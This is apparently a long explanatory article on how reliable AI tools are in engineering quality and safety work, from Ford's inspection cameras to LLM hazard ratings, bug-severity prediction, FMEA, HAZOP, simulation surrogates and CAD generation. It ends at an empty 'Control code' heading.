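On one motor line, according to the article, reflections from shiny copper pins interfered with the cameras, and switching to red lighting raised the share of parts passing first time from 50% to 98%. The change probably removed many false alarms. But a camera that passed every part would score 100%, so this measure can't show whether the number of missed defects changed.

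### Ford's cameras and its veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford became a popular example of AI inspection gone wrong when news outlets ran headlines saying it had rehired hundreds of engineers because AI had failed. The National CIO Review's *Ford's Operational Edge* had previously reported that the company had 900 AI-powered cameras in its plants.

According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra told reporters on a 24 June call that Ford "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems". The results were disappointing, so Ford brought back technical specialists. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. The company had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many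 of them former employees and others from suppliers. They train younger staff, lead quality meetings and reprogram the AI tools.

Some press accounts went further. IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* reported that the company had sacked hundreds of engineers in favour of AI and then rehired them. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reported that the cameras had missed defects that experienced engineers caught. The OECD's AI incident monitor, in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), classified the case, based on press coverage, as one in which AI had caused harm.

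Ford's own account is different. In a statement published by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". It called AI a powerful tool that was only as good as the people using it, and did not mention replacing anyone with AI. In its announcement of 25 June, Ford (2026) cited roughly 300 veteran engineers and did not mention any AI failure.

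The two versions overlap, since Ford's executives did admit that automated systems had underdelivered, and some of the specialists had worked at Ford before. But none of the executives is quoted as saying that Ford dismissed engineers to make way for AI. In *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, Jacobs gives a less dramatic explanation, in which experienced people left and much of their knowledge never reached the data used to train the AI.

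The hiring was already under way almost a year earlier, when Galhotra said in Ford's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company had roughly doubled its number of safety and technical experts.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns the cameras. Poon was talking about design requirements, and the veterans hold weekly reviews to find weaknesses in designs before they reach the factory. A camera that checks whether a connector is seated can't detect that the engineers chose the wrong connector. Meanwhile, Ford kept adding cameras. In *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026), the company said it had more than 1,000 across 33 plants, checking parts such as hoses and electrical connections.

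No error rate is available for either the veterans or the cameras. Ford rose to first place among mass-market brands in an annual survey of new-car quality by the research firm JD Power (2026), with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. But the survey counts only problems in the first three months of ownership, and Ford's biggest gain was in infotainment. Over the same few years, Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, changed how it worked with suppliers and overhauled its software testing. The survey therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the veterans or from the cameras.

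Recalls are also a poor measure of how often the cameras miss defects. Ford issued a record number in 2025, but Galhotra said that about a third of its recalls over three years involved software, and that most of the recent cost came from vehicles designed several years earlier. To find out how often the cameras miss a loose connector, Ford would have to deliberately put loose connectors on the line or re-inspect a sample of the cars that passed.

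### A scratch and a crack on the same bracket

The brake-pedal bracket from the first section could leave the factory with scratched paint or with a cracked weld. The same camera might photograph both defects, but the factory shouldn't treat them alike.

Manufacturers often set limits on cosmetic faults by what the customer will see. Quality Magazine describes a scheme with three classes of surface: the customer will definitely see class A, may see class B and can't see class C. A factory can spend less on inspecting class C surfaces and allow more defects there. Visibility is irrelevant for cracks, because a cracked weld on a class C surface can still cause an accident, and most of a brake-pedal bracket is out of sight.

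The costs lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a second look costs £2, a scratch that reaches the customer costs £20 and a cracked weld costs £100,000 on average. By the rule from the weld study, the factory should check for a scratch when its probability is above 10%, and for a crack when its probability is above 0.002%. Few models could reliably tell a weld with a 0.002% chance of a crack from one with a 0.02% chance. In practice, the factory should therefore test every weld with a method suited to cracks, such as ultrasound, and use the camera as an extra check.

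To support two thresholds, a model has to score each type of defect separately instead of reporting only "defective" or "acceptable". The factory also has to measure the miss rate for each type, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for cracks is high.

The rules for releasing a flagged part should also depend on the suspected defect. A re-inspector can reasonably release a bracket with a suspected scratch after a glance, because the worst outcome is an annoyed customer. If the flag is for a crack that the re-inspector can't see, it makes more sense to require an ultrasonic test before release, because otherwise the 20% error rate applies to the most serious defects.

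### When one missed flaw could kill

For parts such as turbine discs and reactor pipework, engineers look for cracks with non-destructive testing, which covers methods like ultrasound and X-rays that leave the part usable. A single miss rate isn't enough here, because the chance of finding a crack depends heavily on its size. Engineers instead plot a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. In an invented example, the curve for an ultrasonic test might have these values:

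| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 2% |
| 1 mm | 50% |
| 1.5 mm | 90% |
| 2 mm | 98% |
| 3 mm | 99.7% |

A supplier could truthfully claim a miss rate of 0.3% by testing on 3 mm cracks, or 50% by testing on 1 mm cracks. See and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which liquid penetrant testing, where a dye seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible, detected about 50% of flaws. That result is hard to judge without knowing the sizes of the flaws.

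Testers usually summarize the curve with a flaw size called a90/95, the smallest size for which they have 95% confidence that the probability of detection is at least 90%. In the example, the best estimate of the flaw size with a 90% probability of detection is 1.5 mm, but a90/95 might be 1.9 mm because a trial on a limited number of cracks leaves some doubt. A larger trial would bring a90/95 closer to 1.5 mm.

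The simplest demonstration uses flaws of one size. Finding all of 29 flaws is enough, by the calculation behind the rule of three. If the inspector misses one, the trial needs 46 flaws in total.

The 90% detection rate applies to the smallest flaws that matter, and larger ones are easier to find, so it isn't necessarily less demanding than the 99% in the million-part example. Engineers assume that a crack of size a90/95 might remain in the part after inspection. They calculate how long it would take to grow to a dangerous length and schedule the next inspection well before then. A test that finds every long crack but no tiny ones is therefore better than one that finds many tiny cracks but occasionally misses a long one.

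An AI model trained mostly on small cracks might miss a large one because it differs from its training examples. With a conventional ultrasonic test, a bigger crack generally returns a stronger signal, so it is reasonable to assume that detection improves with size. A smooth curve fitted to the AI model's results could hide its failures on large cracks, so testers need to include large flaws and examine each miss individually. They also need to count false alarms on sound material, because a model that flags everything has a perfect detection curve.

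In the European nuclear industry, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes the main guidance on qualifying these tests. Its approach has two parts. The first is a technical justification, a written argument from physics, modelling and earlier results that the method can find the flaws it needs to. The second is a set of trials on test pieces with known flaws. These can include blind trials, where the inspectors aren't told what the pieces contain. In 2021, ENIQ published a recommended practice on qualifying systems that use machine learning.

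A learned model makes the written argument harder, because nobody can work out from physics which echoes it will ignore. The trials therefore have to provide more of the evidence, and they must use flaws that were not in the training data. If developers train a model on artificial cracks and test it on cracks from the same source, it can pass by learning what the artificial ones look like.

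## Severity ratings in defect reports and in hazard analysis

A large car maker receives more warranty claims, dealer reports and software bug reports than its engineers can read on the day they arrive. AI can sort these by severity so engineers know which to read first. It can also rate the severity of hazards in a car that is still being designed. Both tasks are called severity classification, but errors in them have very different consequences. Misranking a bug report usually delays a repair, while misrating a hazard can lead engineers to develop a brake controller to too low a standard, a mistake that few later checks would reveal.

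### Ranking bug reports

In Bugzilla, a program for tracking software bugs, whoever reports a bug picks a severity from a list that runs from "blocker" to "trivial", and the people who sort the reports use that rating to decide what to look at first. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) tested whether models could predict the severity from the text of reports about Eclipse, an open-source tool for writing software. They used four classes, from Critical (a crash, data loss or a security hole) to Trivial (a typo or cosmetic flaw), and scored every model on the same 2,000 reports, about 500 per class.

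The best model was Llama 3 8B, a small open language model that the researchers had trained further on 16,000 labelled reports. It chose the right class for 53% of the test reports. CodeBERT, which is about sixty times smaller, was right for 52%.

These averages hide large differences between classes. The trained Llama 3 recognised only 177 of the 495 Critical reports, or 36%. Qwen 2.5, another small language model with the same extra training, recognised 69% of them but labelled more than half of the Minor reports as Trivial.

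Most of Llama 3's misses would do limited harm, because it rated 293 of the other 318 Critical reports as Major, just one level down. A team that read every report the model rated Critical or Major would see 95% of the Critical reports, but it would have to read 57% of all reports in the test, or about 74% with the original collection's mix of the four classes.

The remaining 25 Critical reports are among the Minor and Trivial ones. If the team reads them a month later, the error causes a month's delay, but if nobody ever reads them, the model is in effect the final check. Warranty claims carry the same risk. A driver who writes that the brake pedal "feels a bit loose" may be describing a cracked weld, and a low rank could hide an early warning about every car of the same model. Kanatov and colleagues conclude that none of their models should route reports without a person checking the result.

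The reference labels are also unreliable, so no model can match them perfectly. The researchers cite an earlier study in which about half of the duplicate reports, which describe the same problem, had different severity ratings.

### Why other studies report 90%

*Bug Severity Prediction in Software Projects Using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also used Eclipse reports. Its ten models were 84% to 90% accurate, but they classified reports only as high or low severity, which is easier than choosing among four classes.

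The mix of severity classes also affects accuracy. In the collection that Kanatov and colleagues used, people had rated only 15% of reports as major or worse, so a program that labeled every report low-severity would be 85% accurate. If the ten models' data had a similar mix, four of the models would have done about as well as that program.

Calculation errors can also make a score wrong. The research by Kanatov and colleagues grew out of a master's thesis whose scoring program added one invented correct answer for every four real answers. That would raise a true accuracy of 53% to 62%. The researchers disclosed the problem, recalculated every figure and released the individual predictions.

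Researchers often report macro-F1 alongside accuracy because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The F1 score for one class combines two numbers. Recall is the share of items in the class that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's labels for that class that are correct. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes. For example, the AI weld inspector in the first section found 90% of the defective welds, but only 15% of its flags were correct, so its F1 for defective welds is 0.26. Its F1 for sound welds is 0.97, which makes its macro-F1 0.62. A system that passed every weld would be 99% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.50, because its F1 for defective welds would be zero. On the bug reports, the trained Llama 3 had a macro-F1 of 0.526.

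### How three ratings become an ASIL

In the car industry, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) before detailed design begins. They combine a malfunction with a driving situation and give the resulting event three ratings:

- Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (a regular part of driving).
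- Controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (with difficulty or not at all).

ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) with a table. This is the part for S3:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that no safety requirement applies, so the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Each step down in severity lowers the result by one grade until it reaches QM.

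Suppose the brake controller ignores the pedal in town traffic. Someone could die (S3), people drive in towns all the time (E4) and few drivers could avoid a collision (C3), so the hazard is rated ASIL D. If the team decided that most drivers could stop in time with the parking brake, it might choose C2, which would lower the rating to ASIL C.

Controllability is especially hard to judge. As a guide, C1 means at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer than 90%. A team rarely has data that could distinguish 99% from 97%.

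The team then writes a safety goal, such as "the car must brake whenever the driver presses the pedal", and gives it the ASIL of the event. The requirements that engineers derive from the goal normally inherit its ASIL. The ASIL affects which design and test methods the engineers use and how thoroughly they must qualify their tools.

If the team records B when the correct grade is D, engineers can carry out every later step as planned and still do too little. Verification won't reveal the mistake, because it checks the controller against requirements that have the wrong grade. A hazard recorded as QM doesn't need a safety goal, so later safety reviews may never consider it again.

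### Nine language models on 3,000 hazard cases

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested language models on this task using 3,000 cases from industrial HARA workshops. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which the car produces unintended drive force, so it may lurch forward. The cases differ in the road, weather, speeds, distances and who is nearby.

Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each rated 1,000 test cases under two kinds of prompt. Both contained the same three solved cases as examples, but one also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers worked out each ASIL from the model's three ratings, so the models did not need to have memorized the table.

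For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few crude rules. For example, the rules rate severity as S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise go by the difference in speed. They rate controllability as C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a safe distance, and as C0 in every other case. The table shows the macro-F1 scores:

| | Simple rules | Best model | Combinations that scored below the rules |
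|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score when it received only examples, giving the right ASIL in 41.5% of cases. When it had to write out its reasoning, its macro-F1 fell from 0.261 to 0.122, below the score for the simple rules.

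### Real hazards marked as QM

The most dangerous error is to mark a real hazard as QM. With examples alone, the nine models together made this error on 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. When the models had to write out their reasoning, the rate rose to 41.0%. For hazards at ASIL C, the highest rating the engineers gave, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Written reasoning raised the ASIL accuracy of at least six of the nine models but lowered the macro-F1 of seven, so a company that looked only at accuracy could have concluded that it helped. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 44.6% while its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. This is probably because QM is very common in the data, so a model that answers QM more often is right more often, even though it also dismisses more real hazards.

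A single false QM rating may do no harm, because several events can share a safety goal, and the goal takes the highest ASIL among them. Suppose three events should all be ASIL C. If a model marks each one QM 10.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it will mark all three QM about once in 800 attempts. At 39.2%, it will do so about once in 17 attempts. The true risk is probably higher, since a model that overestimates what drivers can do in one situation is likely to do the same in similar ones.

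Because a safety goal takes the highest ASIL among the events it covers, one rating that is too high can raise the whole goal's ASIL and the cost of meeting it. If a goal covers 50 events and a model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rating each one ASIL D, the goal has a 64% chance of ending up at ASIL D.

### From ASIL B to ASIL D

Wu and colleagues describe one case in which the model's rating was too high. A car slowing down at an urban intersection produces unwanted drive force at 40 km/h while a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure but chose C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D.

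The researchers think the model focused on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the distance available to avoid one. A rough calculation supports the engineers. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops from 40 km/h in about 20 metres. That leaves 13 metres to spare, though the unwanted drive force would use up some of it.

This error would waste money rather than endanger anyone, since ASIL D requires much more analysis and testing than ASIL B. But it shows how much the ASIL depends on controllability, which the models rated least accurately. An equally large error in the other direction would classify an ASIL D hazard as ASIL B.

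### How far to trust the SAFARI scores

SAFARI covers only one malfunction, so the models might do better or worse on steering or brake faults. None of the engineers' ratings is ASIL D, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise the hazards that need the most care.

Macro-F1 counts an ASIL C hazard marked QM as no worse an error than one marked ASIL B. It can also depend heavily on a few cases if a class is rare, as some are in this data. The false QM rates are therefore more useful to a safety team than the macro-F1 score of 0.261.

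The reference ratings are an expert consensus that nobody can check against what would really happen. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time before a senior engineer settled the differences. If that rate applied to each of the three ratings independently, the two engineers would agree on all three only 73% of the time. They were also reviewing existing ratings, which probably produces more agreement than rating from scratch. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. Wu and colleagues don't report how an engineer working alone would score on the same test, so it isn't clear how far the models are from human performance.

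AI companies have released newer models since, and the researchers tested none from Anthropic. The prompts contained three examples and a short instruction about which fields to fill in. A prompt with detailed criteria for every rating might have produced better results.

The models also had to describe each hazard in words. Another language model compared their descriptions with the engineers' and scored them from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. With examples alone, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying who was at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 for describing how the malfunction leads to harm in the given situation. The low scores seem to conflict with the paper's statement that models generally did well at describing hazardous events.

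Wu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to missing context. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road colliding with a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car accelerating on a straight urban road and hitting the vehicle ahead. The paper's summary of that case doesn't mention a slope, so the model's input may not have included it. The 0.2 may partly reflect details that the engineers added themselves.

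### Failure mode analysis

Engineers use language models with several other methods of safety analysis. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on the subject. The largest group, 29 papers, deals with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and 16 deal with HARA. The studies show that models can quickly produce useful candidates, but they also miss rare hazards, repeat themselves and propose weak countermeasures. Many studies use published examples that the models may have seen in training, which could make the results look better than they would be on a company's own product.

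In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each part could fail, along with the causes and effects. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, which they use to rank the failures.

The ranking can mislead even when every score is right. Suppose a cracked weld on the brake-pedal bracket scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection, for a product of 120. Scratched paint that scores 2, 8 and 8 gets 128, so a team that followed the ranking would deal with the scratch first. A high severity score therefore needs attention whatever the product.

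In an early test, language models were better at listing failures than at judging them. For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to analyse six consumer products, including fire extinguishers and window blinds. Product safety professionals reviewed the results. ChatGPT did best at brainstorming possible failures and remedies, but the reviewers found errors elsewhere and considered some of its advice too generic or outlandish.

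Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) report a more favourable result in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*. They gave general-purpose language models diagrams of several automotive systems and compared the output with an expert-validated analysis. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70% to 90% accurate on the three scores. They were less reliable at inventing new ways to detect a failure, and poorly drawn diagrams made their output markedly worse.

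Even with 80% accuracy on each score, all three scores will be right for only about half of the failures if the errors are independent. An error of one point may hardly change the ranking, but it could matter if the company requires extra work above a certain severity. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, also lists inconsistent scoring as a limitation of language models.

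### Chemical plants and control systems

Engineers in the process industries use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). A team works through a plant's piping diagram and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow or a vessel had too much pressure.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same diagram to four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can evidently resemble an expert's without being right. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which only about 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. The safeguards the models listed were mostly procedures for people to follow, with little variety. GPT-4o is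 now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

Speed is the clearest advantage. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Few real industrial worksheets are available for comparison, so Liang and Sin relied on experts' opinions of the drafts and gave no accuracy figure. If an engineer needed three minutes to check each row, the review would take 10 hours.

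Results conflict for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Tetteh and colleagues built their tool around. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to apply systems thinking when they worked alone, and didn't build on their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness because STPA is meant to find dangerous interactions between parts. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which tested ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, also found that it may be inadequate without human help, but concluded that it could outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully.

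Tetteh and colleagues analyzed their own tool and identified a further hazard. An engineer may treat the findings of a single run as settled when another run would give different ones. A team can reduce this risk by running the analysis several times and marking the hazards that appear in only some runs.

### What to accept as a suggestion

An engineer can quickly reject a suggested hazard. If a model proposes 30 failure modes for the brake-pedal bracket and 20 are useless, crossing those out takes a few minutes, and one of the other 10 may be something the team had overlooked. A model can therefore reasonably suggest lists of failures, causes and people at risk, components extracted from a diagram, draft wording, and an order for reading bug reports.

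Engineers still need to make their own list of hazards, because crossing out bad suggestions doesn't reveal what the model left out. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* argues that simply asking a model for a list does not suit safety engineering, partly because the results are hard to trace. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues tried to automate as much of a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) as possible and still considered expert review crucial.

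An expert needs to independently judge the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, and any decision to record a hazard as QM. Gangopadhyay and colleagues say that experts should treat a model's risk scores as candidates for review. When assigning an ASIL, it is safer for experts to rate the hazard before they see the model's answer, because a suggested rating can influence them.

The model's rating could then serve as a second opinion, but not a very useful one at SAFARI's level of accuracy. With examples alone, even the best model disagreed with the engineers about the ASIL in 58% of cases. A team that reopened the discussion after every disagreement would revisit more than half of its hazards. It could save time by revisiting only the hazards that the engineers had marked QM and the model had rated ASIL C or D.

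How much error is tolerable in an FMEA severity score depends on how the company uses it. If the score only sets a meeting agenda, an error does about as much harm as a misplaced bug report. An engineer should set the score if the company will use it to choose which welds get an ultrasonic test.

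## Design calculations, simulations, geometry and control code

Engineers can ignore a hazard that an AI tool suggests, but a wall thickness or a line of brake software becomes part of the product, along with any error that nobody notices. Engineers still use AI to produce such outputs, sometimes with tools that are wrong more often than right.

An AI's suggestions can often be wrong as long as a check stops nearly all the faulty ones from reaching the released design. As an invented example, suppose 80% of an AI's designs are wrong, and an automatic check passes every good design but only 1 in 10,000 bad ones. About 1 in 2,500 of the designs that pass is faulty. Now suppose a much better AI is wrong only 10% of the time, but its check passes 1 in 20 bad designs. About 1 in 180 of the designs that pass is then faulty. The tolerable error rate therefore depends heavily on how complete the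 check is. It also depends on how much time and computing each check takes, because the first AI needs about five attempts for each design that passes.

### Learned substitutes for simulation

Engineers calculate a car's drag with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of airflow around the body and can take hours for one shape. A surrogate model trained on earlier CFD runs predicts the pressure on the body in a fraction of a second.

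Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, compared 11 surrogates on 1,154 simulated cars that were not in the training data. They measured the relative error:

relative error = size of (predicted pressure − simulated pressure) / size of simulated pressure

The "size" is the square root of the sum of the squared values at all the points on the surface. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts zero pressure everywhere scores 1. The best surrogate scored 0.136 and took about 31 milliseconds per car.

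The test cars closely resembled the training cars, because the collection consists of variations on eight basic shapes. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained two of the surrogates only on estates and saloons and tested them on fastbacks, which have a long sloping rear, the error rose from about 0.15 to about 0.49. Surrogates trained only on fastbacks did better on the other two types, with errors of about 0.25, but they had nearly twice as many training examples.

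A change of simulation method can reduce accuracy even more. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) trained five surrogates on one collection of simulated cars and tested them on four others, which differed in shape, CFD software and flow conditions. The two most accurate surrogates had pressure errors of about 0.04 on the original collection, but 1.02 and 1.27 on CarBench, one of the other four.

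Further training on ten simulations from the new collection cut the second surrogate's error to about 0.2. But the same model trained from scratch on those ten simulations did just as well, so the surrogate's earlier training had not helped. Across all comparisons, further training beat training from scratch less than half the time, and it made the surrogates less accurate on their original cars.

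Engineers can check a surrogate automatically by running a full simulation of the designs it rates best. This catches the surrogate's errors but not those of the simulation. If the CFD software models the turbulent air behind the car incorrectly, the surrogate learns the mistake and the full simulation repeats it. Engineers need a wind tunnel or a road test to find that error.

CarBench also did not score predictions of drag, the figure designers would use to rank cars. Both studies cover only airflow, so their error rates don't show how accurate surrogates for stress or crashes would be. Crashes may be harder to predict, because a slightly thinner panel can fold in a completely different way.

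### Screening 10,000 brackets

Suppose a program generates 10,000 shapes for the brake-pedal bracket, and the team wants the lightest one that is strong enough. Weight can be calculated from the geometry, but strength requires a simulation. Simulating every shape, at an hour each, would take about 14 months on one computer. A surrogate that takes 30 milliseconds per shape can screen them all in five minutes. The team then runs the full simulation on the 20 lightest shapes that the surrogate predicts are strong enough, which takes 20 hours.

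Say that 2,000 of the shapes are strong enough. The surrogate wrongly rejects 40% of these and wrongly passes 2% of the weak ones:

| | Strong enough (2,000) | Too weak (8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate passes | 1,200 | 160 |
| Surrogate rejects | 800 | 7,840 |

The only harm from the 800 wrong rejections is that the company may miss a better design. There is a 40% chance that the lightest strong bracket is among them, in which case the company makes a slightly heavier one. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing all ten of the lightest strong brackets is only about 1 in 10,000. The real chance is higher, because a surrogate tends to make the same mistake on similar shapes. The team can estimate how many strong brackets it is losing by simulating 20 randomly chosen rejected shapes. On these numbers, about two would be strong enough.

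The 160 weak brackets that the surrogate passed are more dangerous. They make up 12% of the shapes it passed, but probably a much larger share of the 20 lightest, because thin brackets tend to be both light and weak. Searching for an extreme design tends to pick out the surrogate's mistakes in this way. If 12 of the 20 are too weak, the full simulation rejects them and leaves 8, and the surrogate's errors have wasted 12 hours of computing.

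But suppose the full simulation covers only a single hard push on the pedal, and 3 of the remaining 8 brackets would crack after years of ordinary braking. The simulation passes all 3 because it doesn't calculate fatigue. A perfect surrogate would pass them too, since it was trained on simulations of the same single push. The team can therefore accept a surrogate that wrongly rejects 40% of good designs, but it still needs a fatigue analysis and a test rig that presses real brackets repeatedly.

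### Geometry that looks right

Once an LLM's program has built a shape in CAD, conventional software can check that the shape is a valid solid and meets manufacturing rules, measure its dimensions, and calculate how it responds to loads.

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on descriptions and pictures of 300 parts. The models wrote 2,400 programs, of which 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those also met the engineering requirements and manufacturing rules. The rules were basic, such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm. The models were much better at editing existing parts. Depending on the model, 59% to 72% of edits made the requested change without damaging anything else.

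Singh and colleagues also rebuilt each part at several settings, because a faulty program can pass a check at one setting by luck. One program was supposed to let the engineer change the radius of a flange, the flat rim that bolts onto another part, but it wrongly tied the ring of bolt holes and the base of a cone to the same radius. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals (MPa), compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference design.

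Load requirements are harder to meet. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 design briefs from sources such as patents and engineering standards. One brief is for an off-road vehicle frame that must survive a rollover without bending more than 25 mm at the driver's helmet. None of the 400 first attempts by agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement. After one round of feedback from the load analysis, 1 of 400 revised designs did. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief and met every requirement in 9 of the 50.

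That is a poor success rate for a designer, but the load analysis rejected the failures automatically. The analysis can also find faults that aren't visible. For example, one spacecraft panel needed almost no change to its outer shape because its main errors were in density and mass.

AI can do well when the goal is a number that a simulation calculates. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an LLM agent redesigned a magnesium stent, a tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 values in its CAD model. With 15 simulations and $19 of LLM use, the agent cut the target measure of strain by a third, while a commercial shape optimiser starting from the same design cut it by a tenth. The paper does not show whether the method works as well on other kinds of part.

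Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so more of the faults that remain are ones the checks can't detect. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model. In 12 tasks, it designed parts from a written description and met every listed requirement, and 11 of the results were valid solids. Yet some designs had faults that no listed requirement covered, with gaps where parts should join or drive components that nothing held in place, so they couldn't transmit motion.

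Letting GPT-6 Astra check its own work did not reliably help. It inspected and revised its designs repeatedly, but some revisions made the errors worse.

### Calculations, drawings and standards

Language models also draft hand calculations, write requirements and look up values in drawings and standards. The arithmetic is the easiest part to check, because a conventional program can repeat it.

Suppose an LLM calculates the bending stress in a flat plate of the bracket. The formula is 6M / (b × t²), where M is the bending moment, b is the width of the plate and t is its thickness. With a moment of 60,000 newton-millimetres and a width of 50 mm, a plate 8 mm thick has a stress of 112.5 MPa, which is below the limit of 150 MPa. But the thickness on the drawing is 6 mm, which gives a stress of 200 MPa. A program that repeats the calculation with 8 mm will get the same wrong answer, so an engineer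 has to check the thickness against the drawing to find the mistake.

AI models often misread engineering drawings. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 full-size drawings. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 53% correctly on average across three fields, and 59% for mechanical drawings. An answer scored nothing if any essential part was wrong. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Anthropic model.

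Of the errors that Li and colleagues classified, only 12% came from misreading a local detail. Nearly half came from failing to relate parts of the drawing to one another, such as matching a feature in one view to the same feature in another. A program that rereads the numbers would therefore miss most of these errors. Giving four models four overlapping close-ups as well as the whole drawing raised their average score from 36% to 49%.

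*MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger set of 20,778 questions on 3,281 mechanical drawings. Some require the model to spot faults that experts added to the drawings, such as a missing dimension or an incorrect size. A small model trained on these drawings beat the best commercial model by 7.57 percentage points overall. However, many of the reference answers came from a vote among several AI models. If most of those models misread a drawing the same way, the test counts their mistake as the right answer.

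GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that drawings of products with several parts are still difficult. Zou and colleagues gave it eight sets of drawings to turn into CAD models, including three for products with several parts. Of those three models, one fitted together, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled because it had missing features and wrong dimensions.

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 101 whole design tasks in nine fields, such as designing a controller or a load-bearing structure. They judged most answers by simulation or other engineering software. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a pass rate of 34%, and no model solved any of the analogue chip problems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

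Software can confirm that a sentence an LLM quotes from a standard appears in the document, but not that the clause applies to this bracket or that no later clause makes an exception. Similarly, a rule checker can find a missing unit or a vague word such as "adequate" in a requirement drafted by an LLM, but it will pass "The bracket shall withstand 800 newtons" whether or not 800 is the right number.

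### Control code

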